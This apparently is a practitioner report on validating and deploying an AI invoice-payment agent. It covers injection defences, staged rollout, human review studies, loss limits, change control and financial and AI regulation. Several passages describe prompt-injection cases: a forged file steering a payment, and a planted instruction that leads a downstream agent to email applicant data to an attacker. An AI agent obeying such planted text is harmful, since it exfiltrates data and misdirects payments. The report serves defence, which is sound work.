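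With its protections on, the agent completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. That low attack success rate makes the protection look slightly better than it is. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that the agent's program would never use, so separating the two models was generally enough to stop the attack. The other 47 combinations are the better test of the labels and policies.

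Both successful attacks used the same task: a user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents. According to Garby and colleagues, the original tests of CaMeL had the same kind of failure, which CaMeL's developers considered outside the attacks it was meant to stop. Forbidding endorsement blocks this attack, but it also prevents the agent from doing the task when the file is genuine.

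The invoice agent has the same kind of job, since it takes its payment instructions from documents. Labels show where an account number came from but not whether it belongs to the supplier, so the manufacturer still needs its account check.

Agents that pass work to each other create another weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent included its summary in a message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The third agent sent the summary to Slack and also emailed it to the attacker.

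The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0% with the new channels. The researchers calculate that each model's true rate could be as high as 0.4%. They also caution against relying too heavily on the zero result, because one model had no successful attacks even without CaMeL, and a stronger adaptive attack might have worked.

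Nikolaou and colleagues find some problems before the program runs by checking every path it could take against rules about the order of events, such as a rule that the account check must come before any payment. If a path breaks a rule, the model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types. If a clerk pastes an attacker's text from a supplier's email into a request, the privileged model reads it. CaMeL also doesn't inspect the agent's final output. If a forged invoice includes a telephone number for "confirming" a new account, the agent may repeat it in a summary, and the clerk may call the fraudster. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning requests and outputs for suspicious text, but adaptive attackers often get past such filters. Requiring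 clerks to use only the telephone numbers already on file would be more dependable.

### What "validated" can mean

These designs shift trust from the model to the labels, the policies and the company's records. Programmers can inspect and test those parts more thoroughly than they can test a model's response to every possible email. Someone still has to write the right policies and keep the records accurate.

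A system can therefore be validated only in a limited sense: it is secure enough for a stated use, against stated attacks, until a stated change. The manufacturer could write this down for the invoice agent:

- **Use:** The agent may queue payments for typed PDF invoices that match an open purchase order, to accounts already in the supplier records. Clerks handle all other invoices.
- **Attacks covered:** Outsiders send forged invoices, including outsiders who know how the account check works. Suppliers try to obtain rivals' prices. Employees try to use the agent to exceed their own permissions.
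- **Attacks not covered:** An employee with access to the supplier records changes an account number. A genuine supplier bills for goods it never delivered.
- **Evidence:** None of 200 forged invoices caused a false payment, which puts the success rate of similar attacks below 1.5% if the attempts were independent. Programmers also reviewed and tested the account check separately.
- **Valid until:** Somebody changes the model, its instructions, its tools, the account check, or the list of people and systems that can edit the supplier records.

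The manager responsible for the residual risk can accept or refuse a statement like this, because it shows what the tests left out. The manufacturer needs its supplier to keep the model version unchanged or give notice of changes, so that it knows when the statement has lapsed.

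## Connecting the system in stages, and testing again after changes

The invoice agent has passed its tests in the isolated environment, and the manufacturer has recorded what those tests covered. Somebody now has to decide whether to connect the agent to live systems, and how much it may do there.

### Who signs, and what they see

US federal agencies make a similar decision about their computer systems under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). A senior manager, called the authorising official, must approve each system. At CMS, which runs Medicare and Medicaid, this is the chief information officer. Staff assemble a package of documents, and the official decides whether the risk to the agency and to other people is acceptable. An older version of the rule, reproduced in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, describes the result as a written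 decision in which the official explicitly accepts the risk.

The manufacturer's package could be much shorter than a federal one:

- The statement of what the agent may do, which attacks the tests covered and which they left out.
- The results of every round of testing, including the failures and the repairs.
- Known flaws that nobody has fixed.
- The most the company could lose at the next stage.
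- A plan for switching the agent off and doing the work by hand.

The failed rounds belong in the package because they show where the system is fragile. A manager who saw only the last round would not learn that an earlier version of the account check let through invoices from unlisted companies.

The finance director is a sensible person to sign, since false payments come out of the finance budget. The manager who runs the agent project is a poor choice, because they have probably promised savings by a certain date and would have to explain a refusal as a failure of their own project.

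Bank supervisors have long worried about this conflict of interest. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get changes made. The guidance isn't binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing, but the conflict is the same for an agent. The regulators care more about how rigorous a review is than about where the reviewers sit in the organisation, so a manufacturer with no validation department could ask its security manager or an outside tester for a short written opinion that goes straight to the finance director. Some regulated firms have legal duties on this point.

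The finance director can accept the residual risk, refuse it, or accept it with conditions. An acceptance might read: "I accept that the agent could make false payments totalling up to $100,000 before we stop it. This approval ends on 30 June, or earlier if anyone changes the system. It does not cover suppliers whose bank details changed in the last 90 days." A refusal should also be in writing and state what evidence would change the decision. Otherwise the project team may ask again next month without new evidence, when people are more impatient for approval.

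The end date matters because people forget to look again. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the organisation checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents then start relying on that agent's output, so a later break-in does more damage than anyone had considered at the start.

### Five stages, and the first two

An organisation can approve a system to start without giving it full access. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged method based on interviews, surveys and workshops with Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes. The organisation sets a threshold for each next step in advance, but treats it as provisional because real use gives the best evidence. The thresholds mainly concern whether a system is worth having, and the paper doesn't measure whether staged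 projects go wrong less often. The method still suits security, for the same reason that it helps to agree pass marks before testing.

Thresholds need to be provisional because people discover some of their requirements only by watching the system work. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

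The manufacturer could set these rules. No standard fixes the numbers.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Promote when | Send back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Read live mail; its proposed payments go only to a log | 20 working days have passed and somebody has explained every disagreement with the clerks | It leaks a record or tries to reach a blocked address |
| Read-only access | Search live orders and supplier records; clerks enter the payments | 10 working days pass without a leak or a false payment | A clerk pays a wrong account because of its suggestion |
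| Approved actions | Prepare payments; a clerk approves each one | 1,500 careful audits find no mistake, and clerks catch at least 9 of 10 planted errors | A false payment gets past the clerk |
| Automatic actions under a limit | Pay small invoices without approval | Three months pass with no false payment and no missed daily check | One false payment, or a daily check that nobody did |
| Wider use | Pay larger invoices, or new kinds of invoice | The finance director signs for each extension | The same failures as in the previous stage |

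After a failure, the agent goes back at least one stage. It returns to the isolated environment if the cause is unknown or an attacker may be controlling it.

**Shadow mode** means running the agent on real inputs while a log records its outputs and nobody acts on them. The clerks process the same invoices as usual. At 200 invoices a day, the manufacturer has 4,000 pairs of decisions to compare after 20 working days. Suppose the agent and the clerks disagree on 120. Somebody has to look into each one, because clerks make mistakes too. Perhaps 85 are the agent's errors, 30 are the clerks', and 5 stay unclear. Eleven of the agent's errors involve invoices that suppliers had sent twice and the agent would have paid twice. None of the five security tests covered duplicates, so programmers add a check for them.

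The testers can learn little about fraud from the comparison, since perhaps no fraudster wrote to the company that month. They should send their own forgeries to the live mailbox, using account numbers that can't receive money. Unlike the earlier tests, shadow mode also risks leaking real secrets, because the agent now reads real prices and attachments.

**Read-only access** lets the agent search the live records through an account that can't change them. This shows the manufacturer whether the live systems behave like the copies. For example, on the live systems a buyer may amend an order while the agent is reading it, or searches may time out at the end of the month, when many other people are using the database.

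At this stage, clerks see the agent's suggestions beside each invoice. The agent can't write to anything, but a clerk may copy a wrong account number from a suggestion and make a false payment. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by always taking the suggested account number from the supplier records, never from the invoice.

### How well human approval protects

In the third stage, the agent prepares a payment and a clerk has to approve it. Many organisations depend on people in this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. Recent experiments suggest that reviewers miss a large share of bad actions.

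Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent that asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

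Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people might take more care when guarding their own files. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with reviewers getting tired, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start.

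Reviewers did better when supervising was their only task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry oversee a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They readily allowed an action that looked helpful: 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let the assistant read their bank transactions. The study took about 11 minutes, so participants' attention had little time to fade. Some people would have welcomed the extra actions, so not every approval was a mistake.

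Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the system asked them about. They felt no less in control than the others.

A forged invoice is harder to spot than a dangerous command, because everything the clerk can see looks right. In the closest experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking a clerk "are you sure?"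 would probably add little.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task the agent had obviously failed. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11, though that figure comes from only six people. Skill in the programming language helped, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The manufacturer should therefore choose reviewers who know its suppliers well, whether or not they know much about AI.

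Reports from ordinary use describe similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skimmed them.

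One remedy is to ask people for approval less often and show them more each time. Anthropic's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they evidently read them. Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Singapore's IMDA, the government body for digital industry, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, along with regular audits of whether the oversight still works.

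A clerk who spends ten seconds on each of 200 payments finishes in about half an hour and has checked almost nothing. The manufacturer could have a simple program pick out the 20 riskiest, such as first payments to a supplier, large payments and payments to recently changed accounts. The clerk would spend five minutes on each, comparing the invoice, the order and the supplier's record, which would take an hour and forty minutes a day. The other 180 would still need the clerk's approval, but the manufacturer should assume that this adds little to the protection from the account check.

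The manufacturer also has to measure how many errors its own clerks catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the requests, and tracking how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour and how long each approval takes. The manufacturer could plant ten false payments a month, again with accounts that can't receive money. If the clerks catch nine, that is a good sign, though with only ten planted errors the true rate could be as low as 55%. If they catch three, human approval gives very little protection, and the manufacturer should plan as if the agent were already paying on its own. Even a good score may overstate how many real errors the clerks catch, since planted errors can be easier to find.

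The amount of human review an agent needs is also worth comparing when choosing a model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### When to stop reviewing small payments

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives a rule for dropping human review. Before it stops reviewing a kind of task, the organisation needs roughly 3/q audits of such tasks without finding an error, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. This is the 3/n rule for clean tests, rearranged to give the number of tests.

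Suppose a proper check of a small invoice costs $1 of a clerk's time, and an ordinary mistake costs $500 to fix. Checking costs more than it saves if fewer than one invoice in 500 has a mistake, so q is 0.2% and the manufacturer needs 1,500 clean audits. At 50 small invoices a day, that takes 30 working days. An audit means comparing the payment with the order and the supplier's record. Routine approvals don't count, because a clerk who misses errors would also produce a clean record.

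The calculation covers ordinary mistakes, but fraudsters repeat whatever works, so the manufacturer also needs a limit on how much the agent can pay before somebody stops it.

### How much automatic payments can lose

The manufacturer lets the agent pay invoices of up to $1,000 without approval, at most 50 a day, and expects to notice an error and stop the agent within two days. The most it can lose in false payments is then:

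$1,000 × 50 × 2 = $100,000

This assumes the worst case, in which the account check has failed and every payment goes to a criminal. It doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks, so it still holds if a new kind of prompt injection appears. Lowering any of the three numbers lowers the loss proportionally.

| Change | Largest payment | Payments a day | Days until stopped | Most that can be lost |
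|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000 | 50 | 2 | $100,000 |
| Lower cap | $500 | 50 | 2 | $50,000 |
| Fewer payments | $1,000 | 20 | 2 | $40,000 |
| Faster detection | $1,000 | 50 | 1 | $50,000 |
| All three | $500 | 20 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Nobody notices for 20 working days | $1,000 | 50 | 20 | $1,000,000 |

The first two numbers are settings that the payment system should enforce, not the agent's instructions. The company must also keep a single count of payments, because if two copies of the agent run at once and each counts only its own, the real limit is 100 a day. A cap on the total paid per day is better still. If the 50 payments usually come to about $15,000, a daily cap of $20,000 would rarely delay an honest invoice and would cut the worst two-day loss to $40,000.

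The two days are an estimate and the weakest part of the calculation. If the company relies on suppliers to complain about missing money, it may wait a month. It needs a daily check with a named person responsible, including on weekends if the agent pays then. The check could compare each payment with a copy of the supplier records that neither the agent nor the purchasing department can edit. Holding payments overnight until they have been checked would prevent the losses that the check can detect.

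Calling suppliers catches frauds that comparing records cannot. Suppose a clerk calls five of the 50 suppliers each day, chosen at random, to confirm their accounts. The first call reveals the fraud if all 50 payments are false, but if only one is, the clerk has a 10% chance of finding it that day. Smaller thefts therefore take longer to detect, but the losses grow more slowly. A fraudster who steals $1,000 a day through one false payment would last about ten working days on average and take about $10,000.

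The limit covers only the money paid out, not losses from leaked prices or from the production line stopping because the real bearings supplier wasn't paid. The finance director should see these losses listed next to the $100,000, even if nobody can estimate them reliably.

This stage shows how the agent performs when most payments go through without a human checking them first. It also shows whether staff keep doing the daily check after weeks without an error, so one missed check brings back human approval.

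For **wider use**, the manufacturer should change one thing at a time, such as raising the cap to $5,000 or admitting photographed invoices. A cap of $5,000 with the other settings unchanged would allow a loss of $500,000. Photographed invoices would not change the maximum loss, but the tests did not cover them, so they have to start again in shadow mode. The greatest danger at this stage is that other departments start relying on the agent without telling anyone. For example, the treasurer may begin forecasting cash from its queue, and a failure would then do more harm.

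### When a validation expires

The approval applies to the system that the testers attacked. Five kinds of change can make it a different system:

| Change | Example | What the manufacturer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier retires the version in use | All five security tests, then shadow mode |
| Tool | The agent can now reply to suppliers | The harm rating, and tests for leaks, the perimeter and borrowed authority |
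| Data source | The agent starts reading delivery notes | Forged-invoice and price-list tests, with attacks hidden in the notes |
| Instruction | A new sentence tells the agent to handle urgent invoices first | Forged-invoice test, with forgeries that claim urgency |
| Permission | The payment cap rises | The loss calculation, the borrowed-authority test and the signature |

The agent's instructions need the same change control as program code. Adding a sentence about urgent invoices, for example, gives a fraudster a new way to influence the agent, yet staff may make that change without asking anyone because it looks harmless.

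A validation can also expire when the system itself hasn't changed. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it. The same would happen to the invoice agent if the purchasing department gave its own agent permission to edit the supplier records that the account check relies on. Krentsel and colleagues recommend writing down the assumptions that a validation depends on, monitoring them and tracking their versions. Every night, a small program could compare the list of people and systems that can edit supplier records with the approved list, and suspend automatic payments if the two differ.

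Suppliers often offer a model under a general name, which leads to the newest version, and a dated name, which leads to a fixed one. The manufacturer can pin the version by using the dated name, which stops the supplier from changing the model unannounced. Pinning doesn't necessarily freeze the filters and other software that the supplier runs around the model, so the manufacturer should repeat its main tests every month even if the version hasn't changed.

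Pinning lasts only until the supplier retires the version. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and Amazon's Bedrock service promised at least six months. Suppliers can revise such policies, so a customer that needs a certain period should write it into the contract. If the automated tests and new human attacks take three weeks and shadow mode takes four, 60 days' notice leaves the manufacturer about a week and a half for repairs and the signature. The manufacturer would do better to start testing a successor as soon as one appears. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the files as long as it likes.

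Much of the retesting can be automatic. When somebody proposes a change, a program builds the changed system in the isolated environment, sends it the stored forgeries and honest invoices overnight, and blocks the change if any result misses its pass mark. The program should record what the model proposed as well as what reached the queue. Suppose the old model accepted 14 of 200 forgeries and the new one accepts 45, but the account check stops them all in both cases. Both versions pass, but the finance director should know that the company now depends much more on that check.

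Stored attacks rarely reveal a new weakness, so a change of model also calls for people who try to break the new version.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

If every small change needs the finance director's signature, staff will either put off useful repairs or make them without approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers want to keep improving the software, but a significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA.

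Congress addressed this in 2022 by giving the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The maker submits the plan along with the device. It describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one and what results count as a pass, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, a maker that follows it can make those changes without a new application, but must take any other significant change back to the FDA.

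The manufacturer can borrow the idea, with the finance director in the regulator's place:

- **Changes allowed in advance:** new invoice layouts, corrections to the instructions for reading dates and amounts, and security updates to the PDF reader.
- **Conditions:** the automated tests meet every pass mark, the changed system spends five days in shadow mode, and the payment cap drops to $500 for the following two weeks.
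- **Changes that need a new signature:** a new tool or data source, a higher limit, and any change to the account check.

A new model version is difficult to plan for because the manufacturer can't predict how it will behave, whereas it can describe a new invoice layout in advance. The plan can include the tests for a new model and the testers' time, but the finance director should still see the results before the new model pays anyone.

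An urgent security update can't always wait five days. The Federal Reserve accepts that people sometimes urgently need to use a model before its validation is complete. In those cases, it suggests limiting the model's use, monitoring it more closely and telling the people affected about its limitations. For the invoice agent, this could mean installing the update immediately and requiring human approval of every payment until the tests finish.

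### Taking the system out of use

Any clerk should be able to stop the agent, but only the finance director should be able to restart it. A clerk who needs permission to stop it may hesitate while false payments go out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The manufacturer could suspend automatic payments if the agent proposes paying three unknown accounts within an hour. This would occasionally block legitimate payments, and some fraudsters would stay below the threshold.

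If the trouble started with a recent change, the manufacturer can go back to an earlier version. To do this, it needs a stored copy of every part of that version, including the instructions, tool settings and account-check code, and the name of the pinned model. Restoring the old instructions with a new model would create an untested combination. The rollback also fails if the supplier has retired the old model, so the manufacturer should keep the previous version available until the new one has finished its trial. If the old version contains a flaw that the new one fixed, the agent should stay off.

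If an attacker may have controlled the agent, staff should first revoke its credentials, including any it passed to other programs. They should then hold queued payments and ask the bank to recall recent ones. Restoring an earlier version of the agent does not disable a stolen key or recover a payment already sent. Before reconnecting the agent, staff also need to check any records that it or the attacker could have changed.

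In the meantime, the company still has to pay its suppliers. If an invoice takes six minutes by hand, 200 invoices a day take 20 hours of work. A company that has kept only one clerk, who can process 75 a day, falls behind by 125 invoices a day, or 625 in a working week. It should decide in advance which suppliers to pay first, probably starting with those whose deliveries keep the production lines running, and arrange for former invoice clerks in other departments to help.

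Those people also need practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills needed to oversee it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They draw on earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation, and don't measure how quickly an invoice clerk would lose the skill. They recommend that organisations rotate staff and take steps to preserve their skills. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly suggests reserving a share of decisions for people.

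The manufacturer could have clerks process 20 randomly chosen invoices a day without seeing the agent's suggestions. This takes two hours, but it keeps the manual procedure up to date and gives the company independent decisions to compare with the agent's. Once or twice a year, the company could also switch the agent off for a full day without warning, to find out whether the clerks can still reach the records they need and how quickly the backlog grows.

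## What regulators require before use in critical processes

None of the main rules for banks, US federal agencies, industrial plants and high-risk AI in the European Union requires an organisation to isolate every AI system until someone has validated its security. Two come close. EU financial firms must test computer systems before using them and keep test environments separate from production. US federal agencies can't operate a computer system until an official has accepted its risk. The other rules call for testing or risk management, usually with exceptions, and several are only advice.

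Almost none of these requirements apply to the manufacturer with the invoice agent. It isn't a bank or a government agency, and EU law doesn't class invoice processing as high-risk. Data protection law covers the names in its suppliers' emails, but the manufacturer can decide for itself whether to ringfence the agent. A bank that used a similar agent to prepare its customers' payments would have less choice about ringfencing it.

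### US banks: guidance that leaves out agents

From 2011 to April 2026, US bank supervisors relied on a guidance letter called SR 11-7. It covered models in the older sense, such as the statistical formulas banks use to price loans or estimate losses. It called for independent validation, generally by people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. Developers who check their own models tend to repeat the assumptions they made when building them.

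If validators found serious deficiencies in a model, SR 11-7 called for the bank to fix them before using the model, or to use it only under very tight constraints. If the bank couldn't validate a model before using it, perhaps because it had too little data, it was to document the gap, tell the model's users and senior managers, and add other controls. The guidance came close to ringfencing models that had failed validation, but it was looser for models that nobody had validated yet.

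The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the letter on 17 April 2026. Under the new guidance, validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", with the exception for urgent needs described in the previous section. The regulators dropped the sentence about not using a deficient model and now say that validation clarifies how a model should be used and whether it may need corrective action, which leaves more to the bank's judgment.

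Under the new guidance, validators examine a model's design and the evidence behind it, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor it as conditions change. The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The bank then has to learn what it can about the design and check the results itself.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank for not following it. Lending on an unvalidated model therefore doesn't in itself break a rule, but regulators can still act against a bank if poor model management leads it to break the law or operate unsafely.

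The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but the regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of such systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that these tools are not exempt from supervision, because banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to them. Reuters reported in June that supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

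The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, to mean AI in general. It ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm that a failure or misuse could cause. In one of its examples, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The manufacturer's three levels of isolation are based on the same idea.

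Before deploying an agent, a bank "may" write down what the agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it, under the OCC's framework. The word "may" is deliberate, because the framework creates no new expectations for banks and no enforceable requirements (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). An examiner can still ask for the document, and a bank that has connected an agent to its payment system without one will have to explain why.

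### UK banks: temporary exceptions

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's approval to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Like the US guidance, it is not law, but the PRA expects each firm to make a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk.

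The PRA's SS1/23 covers more kinds of system than the US guidance. US regulators define a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, and exclude software that follows fixed rules. The PRA's definition also includes methods with qualitative outputs, and the PRA asks firms to consider similar controls for complex rule-based systems that strongly affect business decisions. An AI agent could therefore fall within SS1/23 even though the US guidance excludes it.

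The PRA treats a UK bank's use of an unapproved model as an exception, which should be temporary and which senior management should agree to. If validation finds a significant deficiency, the bank should restrict the model, for example by allowing it only under strict controls or banning it for certain purposes.

### EU financial firms: separate environments by law

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding law and has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies in the EU since 17 January 2025. It has no chapter on AI, but it covers a firm's computer systems in general, including AI agents.

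DORA's strictest duties apply to systems that support a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if disrupting it would materially harm the firm's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its failure would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence or with financial services law. Under the second test, a function can be critical even if no customer would notice it stopping, such as a bank's reporting to its supervisor.

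This definition is narrower than one a company might choose. At a bank, it would almost certainly cover preparing customers' payments but probably not paying the bank's stationery supplier, even though a forged invoice could cost the bank money.

The detailed rules are in a 2024 regulation that supplements DORA, and they resemble ringfencing more than anything else in this section:

- Firms must test and approve all systems before use and after maintenance, with more testing for more critical ones.
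- They must keep production separate from development and testing, including the accounts, data and connections.
- They may test in production only in identified cases, for a stated reason and a limited time, and with approval.
- Test environments should normally hold only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised copies of live data. Firms need approval to use real data, and only for a particular test and a limited period.

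A bank that followed these rules with an invoice agent would have many of the manufacturer's controls: a separate account, masked records and a decision before connecting the agent. The testing requirements differ, because the rules require proof that a new system works as intended but set no pass mark for prompt injection. A bank could therefore satisfy them with ordinary software tests that reveal little about an agent.

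Besides requiring separation before use, DORA requires all but the smallest firms to test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers can be employees or outsiders but must be independent. Some larger firms, selected by supervisors, must also undergo a harder test at least every three years, in which skilled attackers imitate real criminals. This test takes place on live production systems because testing a copy can miss important weaknesses.

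### The EU AI Act: duties that start in December 2027

The AI Act regulates AI systems by their use. The uses it classes as high-risk include scoring people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, and acting as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used only for convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. For example, an AI system that reduces the electricity used by a water company's pumps is high-risk if a fault could let untreated water into the supply, but not if the worst outcome is a larger bill.

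Under the EU AI Act, the developer (legally the "provider") of a high-risk system must test it against preset measures and thresholds before selling it or putting it into service. The system also needs an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the developer itself assesses whether the system meets the requirements. Outside bodies check certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check.

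None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

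Many systems will be exempt even after the deadline, because the duties apply to those already on the market or in use only if their design later changes significantly. According to Cooley, the exemption also covers later units of the same model, so a supplier can keep selling an old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A company that rushes a hiring tool into use in November 2027 could avoid the testing duties for years, whereas ringfencing is meant to keep systems out of use until they have been validated.

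The amendment also lets some high-risk systems avoid a second cybersecurity assessment. If a system is also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets that law's conditions, regulators will treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The result therefore depends on how well the Cyber Resilience Act assessment deals with attacks specific to AI.

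The rules also change for companies that build on other firms' models. A company that turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for screening job applicants, for example, takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The developer can avoid these obligations by clearly stating in advance that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many developers will probably do so. Customers should read those terms before they start building.

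After approval, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA takes a similar approach to medical devices by authorising change control plans.

### Testing on real people before approval

The AI Act lets a provider test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before the system has passed its assessment, which strict ringfencing would forbid. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, covers temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather data and check compliance. If the provider meets the conditions, the law doesn't treat the test as putting the system into service.

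The conditions for testing provide some of the protection that isolation would. The authorities must approve the provider's plan, and the test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Under Article 60, the people affected must give informed consent, and a provider that tests with a customer must sign an agreement dividing responsibilities between them. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

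That last condition resembles shadow mode. A lender could let a new scoring system assess real applicants who agree to take part, as long as a person can overturn a refusal. The condition would be much harder to meet with a system that sends money.

The July amendment lets member states set up a similar scheme for cars, aircraft, machinery and some other products that have their own safety laws. The new article keeps many of the existing conditions but drops the one about reversing decisions, presumably because a machine's movements cannot be undone. Member states must instead ensure "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, and they will decide how much isolation that involves.

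Providers can also use a regulatory sandbox, where they develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision and according to an agreed plan. Every member state must have one running, alone or with others, by 2 August 2027. Despite its name, a regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and need not isolate the system technically. Singh and colleagues point out that it can produce documented supervision and help regulators learn, but can't supply the technical validation. A provider that tests an agent in one still has to build a technical sandbox that blocks network connections.

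### US federal agencies: test first, with waivers

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds federal agencies but not private companies, and excludes national security systems. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system that decides benefit claims or performs a safety-critical function in a dam or power grid would qualify, but an agent that matches invoices for office chairs probably wouldn't.

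Agencies had to test high-impact AI before deployment in a way that reflected expected real-world results, and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. If an agency couldn't see the supplier's code or model, it had to find another way to test, such as sending the system queries and studying the answers. Agencies also had to write an impact assessment that included a review by someone in the agency who hadn't helped develop the system. They had a year to adopt these practices, and then had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply.

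There are two exceptions to the testing requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after determining in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must keep a record of waivers and report them to OMB. Pilots can also go ahead without all the safeguards if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. Where possible, the people affected should be able to choose whether to take part in a pilot.

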